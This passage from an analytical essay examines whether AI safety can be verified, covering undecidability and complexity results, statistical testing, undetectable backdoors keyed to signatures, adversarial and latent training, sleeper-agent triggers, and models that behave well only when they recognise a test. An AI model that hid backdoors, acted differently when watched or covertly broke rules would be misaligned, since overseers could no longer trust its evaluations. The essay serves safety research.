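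Fox suspects that being moral is a syntactic trait, meaning that two programs can differ in it even if they compute the same function. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. If its program computes the best choice too late, the bus goes over the cliff, even though the program computes the same function as a faster one. Containment may also be syntactic. A program might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer, but anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it depends only on outputs, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. Fox claims that nobody has proved the wider definition undecidable, but this does not show that it is decidable.

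Suppose a reservoir controller must finish within a million steps and never open the gates. This requirement is decidable because the controller can read at most a million symbols in that time. A checker could in principle try every possible first million symbols of a reading, though this would take impractically long.

Now let the time limit grow with the length of the reading, and consider a controller that does the following with a reading of n symbols:

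1. Run T on I for n steps.
2. If T has stopped by then, open the gates. Otherwise, keep them shut.

This controller always finishes quickly, but it opens the gates on some reading if and only if T stops on I. Friendliness can therefore be undecidable even among programs that always finish quickly.

### One program instead of every program

These results lose most of their force when the question is about a particular agent. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which holds that powerful AI cannot be contained, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues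 prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that methods for verifying restricted programs wouldn't work for a superintelligence, because it must be able to run any program and respond to the state of the world. CSER answers that an AI doesn't need to run arbitrary subroutines to solve the problems people care about, and that engineers could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do.

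CSER's reply is right. The ability to run any program doesn't make every use of that ability unpredictable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* overlooks this when it claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system "will display undecidable and irreducible behavior". A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but we can predict what it will do if it only ever runs a clock.

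Requiring friendliness in every situation can even make the question easier to answer. Suppose a controller runs whatever code its users type in. No procedure can predict what it will do for every piece of code, but it is clearly not universally friendly, because a user could type in code that opens the gates.

Undecidability is not an obstacle for a single agent, because either a program that always prints "friendly" or one that always prints "unfriendly" gives the correct answer about it. Developers need a proof of which answer is correct, and such a proof may not exist in the formal system they use. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a controller checks every possible string of symbols, one each night, and opens the gates if it finds a proof of a contradiction in that system. If the system is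 consistent, the gates stay shut forever, but the system can't prove that they will. There are infinitely many controllers like this one, though developers have no reason to build them.

### Building agents that can be checked

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show that no verifier can recognise alignment in every AI, and they draw a constructive conclusion from this. They define alignment with a judge function J(i, o), which is true if output o is acceptable for input i. An AI is aligned if J is true for its output on every input. Any verifier can fail because an AI could contain a copy of it, run it on the AI's own code, and give an unacceptable output if the verifier classifies the AI as aligned.

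They therefore recommend building AI systems from components that are proved to have the desired property, using only operations that are proved to preserve it. Any system built this way also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. The operations must preserve the property because components that each have it can otherwise form a system that lacks it. For example, the three keepers each met the minimal criterion on the guarantee reading, but as a group they flooded the valley.

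The main example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers, which always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, one can run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge each time. A computer that checks a billion inputs per second needs about one second if L is 30, but about 40 trillion years if L is 100.

The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), claims too much. The controller that runs T for n steps always halts, yet no procedure can determine for every such controller whether it will ever open the gates. The problem is decidable in the neural network example because the network halts and its inputs have a fixed length. Halting isn't necessary for a proof either, since an argument from the safe region can cover a controller that runs for ever.

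Checking each output as it occurs is easier than checking every possible output in advance. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that applies the judge to each output and replaces any that it rejects with a default output that it accepts. This guarantees that the judge accepts everything the system does, but the judge must still be defined, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty in practice. In W, the judge must reject silence, and the filter's default output must be "sound the alarm".

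They also warn that the guarantee may not hold when a model runs in a loop. It may be possible to fully check a language model that produces one output and stops, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may do things that no single output reveals. Delayer is such an agent if the judge considers only the effect of one day's postponement. In the 2024 version, they propose forcing the whole system into one of a few final states, perhaps 32, that human specialists can examine. This suits an agent with a task to finish better than one that must run a dam indefinitely.

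### Agents that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that building checkable agents does not solve the problem. The paper accepts that a fixed finite system can be checked exhaustively, but it applies Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. A guarantee covering every possible finite piece of hardware would therefore be impossible in general.

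Trakhtenbrot's theorem is also about arbitrary sentences. It rules out a method that would prove every guarantee of this kind, but many individual guarantees still have proofs. For example, a short proof covers the safe distance between two cars at every speed. A dam usually has one controller whose size the developers know.

The more original part of the paper concerns systems that modify themselves. An operator Φ turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). Let P be a safety property that the program that never produces an output lacks. Gumbau Mezquita makes three assumptions about Φ:

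- The successor's behaviour depends only on the behaviour of x.
- The successor of the program that never produces an output is also unsafe.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can decide for every x whether x and its successor Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property of x.

Gumbau Mezquita then states a stronger corollary, that even if we know x is safe, no procedure can decide whether its successor will be, and that lasting certification is possible only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing. The paper's own example refutes the first claim. In that example, P means "gives an output for every input", and Φ removes the outputs for all inputs except zero. No successor has P, so a procedure that always answers "no" is always right. The difficulty in the theorem came from not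 knowing whether x had the property, which the corollary assumes we know.

The second half is false as a general claim about self-modification. Suppose a controller rewrites its rainfall forecasts every night, while a separate program that it can't alter blocks any gate command that would leave the safe region. Even if the controller's behaviour never stops changing, one proof about the separate program covers every version. The theorem doesn't apply, because this operator never produces an unsafe successor. The guarantee depends on the controller being unable to alter the separate program, which depends partly on the hardware.

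Gumbau Mezquita also rejects using one AI to supervise another, arguing that any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be equally general. It would then need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. But this argument depends on the assumption that a supervisor learns about a program only from its outputs on a limited set of inputs. A supervisor that reads the code can learn more. A short, simple proof checker can confirm a proof about a far more complicated program because each step of the proof follows fixed rules, even though finding the proof may take great intelligence.

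### The cost of a complete check

A check that is possible in principle can still take too long. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verifying whether a policy is perfectly safe is *coNP-complete*. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Here the proof is one input on which the policy does harm. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known fast method solves any of them in every case.

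The argument turns logical formulas into policies. A controller with 100 on-off sensors might keep the gates shut when a certain formula about the sensors is true and flood the valley when it is false. This controller is safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of sensor readings. A fast method for verifying every such controller could therefore also quickly decide whether a formula is always true, which is a standard coNP-complete problem.

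This part of the paper is sound, but it describes the hardest policies to verify, and many others are easy to verify. If the formula is "sensor 1 is on or sensor 1 is off", anyone can see that it is always true. Yao justifies focusing on the worst case by saying that a capable AI will seek out the rare inputs on which safety fails. That is a good reason to demand safety on the worst *input*, but it doesn't follow that developers must be able to verify the worst *policy*, because they can choose to build one that is easier to check.

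Yao also claims that tolerating a few errors doesn't help. But the theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest nonzero error rate a policy can have. Such tolerances permit no errors at all, so this is the original problem again. The smallest rate shrinks as the number of sensors grows. If all combinations of sensor readings are equally likely, it is already below one in a billion with 30 sensors, and with 100 it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a tolerance of one in a billion for such systems with 30 or more sensors, although Yao says this tolerance falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

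The coNP result was the main claim of the paper's first version. The second version makes a much stronger claim, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. It argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for complex behaviour, but that teaching safety would require examples that only such a list could supply. However, machine learning is useful because systems can generalise from incomplete examples. Whether they generalise well enough is an empirical question, and the incompleteness of the examples doesn't make perfect safety logically impossible.

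The second version also claims that safe neural networks have zero volume among all possible networks, because a small change to a safe network's parameters can make it unsafe. That is true only of networks on the boundary between safe and unsafe. If a network's outputs all stay well below a danger level, they also stay below it after a small enough change. Yao's own experiment fits poorly with the claim, since 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold. Random choices would almost certainly never hit a set with zero volume.

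Another argument is that safe policies are extremely rare, on the assumption that only one of a policy's possible behaviours is safe. But in the reservoir example, many different policies keep the valley safe. Even if safe policies were rare, that wouldn't prove much about whether people could design one. Programmers can write a program that sorts a list, even though almost no random string of symbols is such a program, because they don't choose the symbols at random.

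### What a proof covers

A proof of universal friendliness has the form:

assumptions about the world ⇒ ∀s ∈ S: F(π, s)

A proof guarantees nothing where its assumptions are false. Suppose developers prove that a controller sounds the alarm whenever the gauges show a leak. If a gauge sticks, the controller may stay silent during a leak even though the proof is correct. The proof also covers only the code it describes, so it may not apply if the processor has a fault or someone installs a different version.

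The predicate can be wrong as well. One could prove that Delayer passes the one-step test F₁ in every situation, and the valley would still flood. Melo and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which a network estimates the probability that an image shows a cat. If the program's last step forces every answer to lie between 0 and 1, one can prove that the answer always has the form of a probability, but this doesn't establish whether the image shows a cat.

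Even stating the right theorem is difficult when an agent sees through cameras. Its designers can define which water levels are dangerous, but nobody has an exact formula for identifying images that show people in the water. The designers may therefore be able to prove that the gates keep the water within a limit, but have to rely on tests for the part of the agent that recognises people.

### Random tests

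Successful tests can't prove universal friendliness unless they cover every situation, but they can put an upper limit on the agent's failure rate.

Suppose the agent fails in a proportion p of situations, and testers draw n situations independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

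(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the limit is about three divided by the number of tests. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

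A failure rate of 0.1 per cent still allows one failure a day for an agent that faces 1,000 situations a day. A 99 per cent chance of no failure across a million independent situations would require a rate of one in 100 million, and testers would need 300 million tests without a failure to show it. This may be feasible in a fast simulation. Yao points out that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion would fail about every 11.6 days. At the same speed, the 3 billion tests needed to show that error rate would take about 35 days, if the simulation is accurate and testers can recognise a failure.

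The bound applies only to situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a leak like W occurs on one day in 10,000 years, and each test is a random day. The chance that 3,000 tests include such a leak is about 0.08 per cent, so Bystander would almost certainly pass them all. Testers who know about leaks can test 3,000 different leaks instead, and Bystander would fail at once, but they can do this only for dangers they have thought of.

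The tests also need to be independent, because readings taken every second during one storm may amount to little more than a single test. The rule does not protect against a saboteur who chooses the situation.

The agent's developers can also exploit a fixed set of tests. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any schedule of finite tests known in advance, there is a series of programs that pass every test at every stage and give wrong answers on everything else. Random tests that the developers can't see would quickly expose such a program, because it fails almost everywhere, but they are much less useful against a program that fails on only a few inputs.

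### Undetectable backdoors

Someone who trains a model can hide those few inputs so well that no practical test will find them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues (2022), proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper, a company trains a classifier for a customer and secretly adds a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input.

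One construction can alter any classifier using digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input contains a valid signature. It changes its answer if so and behaves normally otherwise. Producing a valid signature without the key is computationally infeasible, so a customer who can only run the classifier can't find even one input on which it differs from the unaltered version.

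The signature might be hidden in the last digits of the reservoir's gauge readings. The controller would sound the alarm in every leak that testers could simulate, but it would also open the gates for anyone who held the key. Testers who sampled situations at random would correctly estimate a tiny failure rate.

A customer who can read the code might notice that it checks signatures, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for certain simple networks that use random features. No efficient method can distinguish an honestly trained network of this kind from one with a backdoor, even given the complete network and its training data. This rules out a general, efficient inspection that would certify every network free of backdoors.

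The result assumes a malicious trainer, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such backdoors. It also doesn't rule out other protections, such as customers training the model themselves or demanding a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods for removing a backdoor without detecting it, which work when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure.

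### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for failures instead of relying on random samples. In *adversarial training*, a person or program searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves, and the developers then train the model to behave well on them. Paul Christiano proposed using this to prevent catastrophic behaviour, and Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019).

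Their standard is an *acceptability predicate*, which says whether a model's behaviour on an input is acceptable. It plays the same role as F(π, s) and, like the minimal criterion, is meant to exclude disasters without requiring ideal conduct. They want a model that behaves acceptably on every input, including inputs that nobody can construct. For example, a model might behave well unless its input contains the prime factors of a particular enormous number. The adversary can't write down that input because it can't find the factors.

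The relaxed version lets the adversary describe a set of inputs without producing any of them, such as "inputs that contain the factors". An overseer then estimates how likely such inputs are and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on them. Training reduces, roughly, the product of the two:

penalty = probability of such an input × probability of unacceptable behaviour, given such an input

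The overseer has to understand how the model works inside to estimate the second probability without an input to run. Hubinger therefore suggested judging acceptability partly by the model's internal workings, and proposed *myopia*, or optimizing only for the present step, as one property to look for. A myopic model has no reason to scheme for later advantage. But a reservoir controller that optimizes only for today also has no reason to repair the dam in Q.

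Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to detect story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. After adversarial training, people could still find failures, but the time they needed to find one rose from 20 to 44 minutes, or from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool.

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, came closer to Hubinger's proposal. They disturbed a model's internal signals instead of its inputs, so they didn't need to know what would trigger a failure. This usually made models more robust to new attacks than ordinary adversarial training did. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) reported a more worrying result in *Sleeper Agents*. They gave language models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour,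 then applied adversarial training. The models stopped misbehaving on the prompts the trainers had found, but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave well during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent of tests. But they also found that models broke rules less often when they believed they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over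 to real use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

The rule of three assumes that tests are a random sample of the situations in which the agent will work. An agent that can tell the two apart faces two separate domains, and good behaviour in one is compatible with any behaviour in the other. The size of the problem depends on how often the agent recognises a test. Suppose it fails in a proportion q of real situations, recognises a proportion d of tests, always behaves well in those, and treats the rest as real. It then fails in a proportion q(1 − d) of tests. After 3,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives:

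q(1 − d) ≤ 0.1%, so q ≤ 0.1% / (1 − d)

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Upper limit on its real failure rate |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| all | no limit below 100% |

More tests of the same kind lower the limit in every row except the last. Making the tests harder to recognise also helps, for example by replaying records of real work. Tests of mass harm are difficult to disguise this way, because few real records contain an opportunity to drown 2 million people, and an agent given one has good reason to suspect a test.
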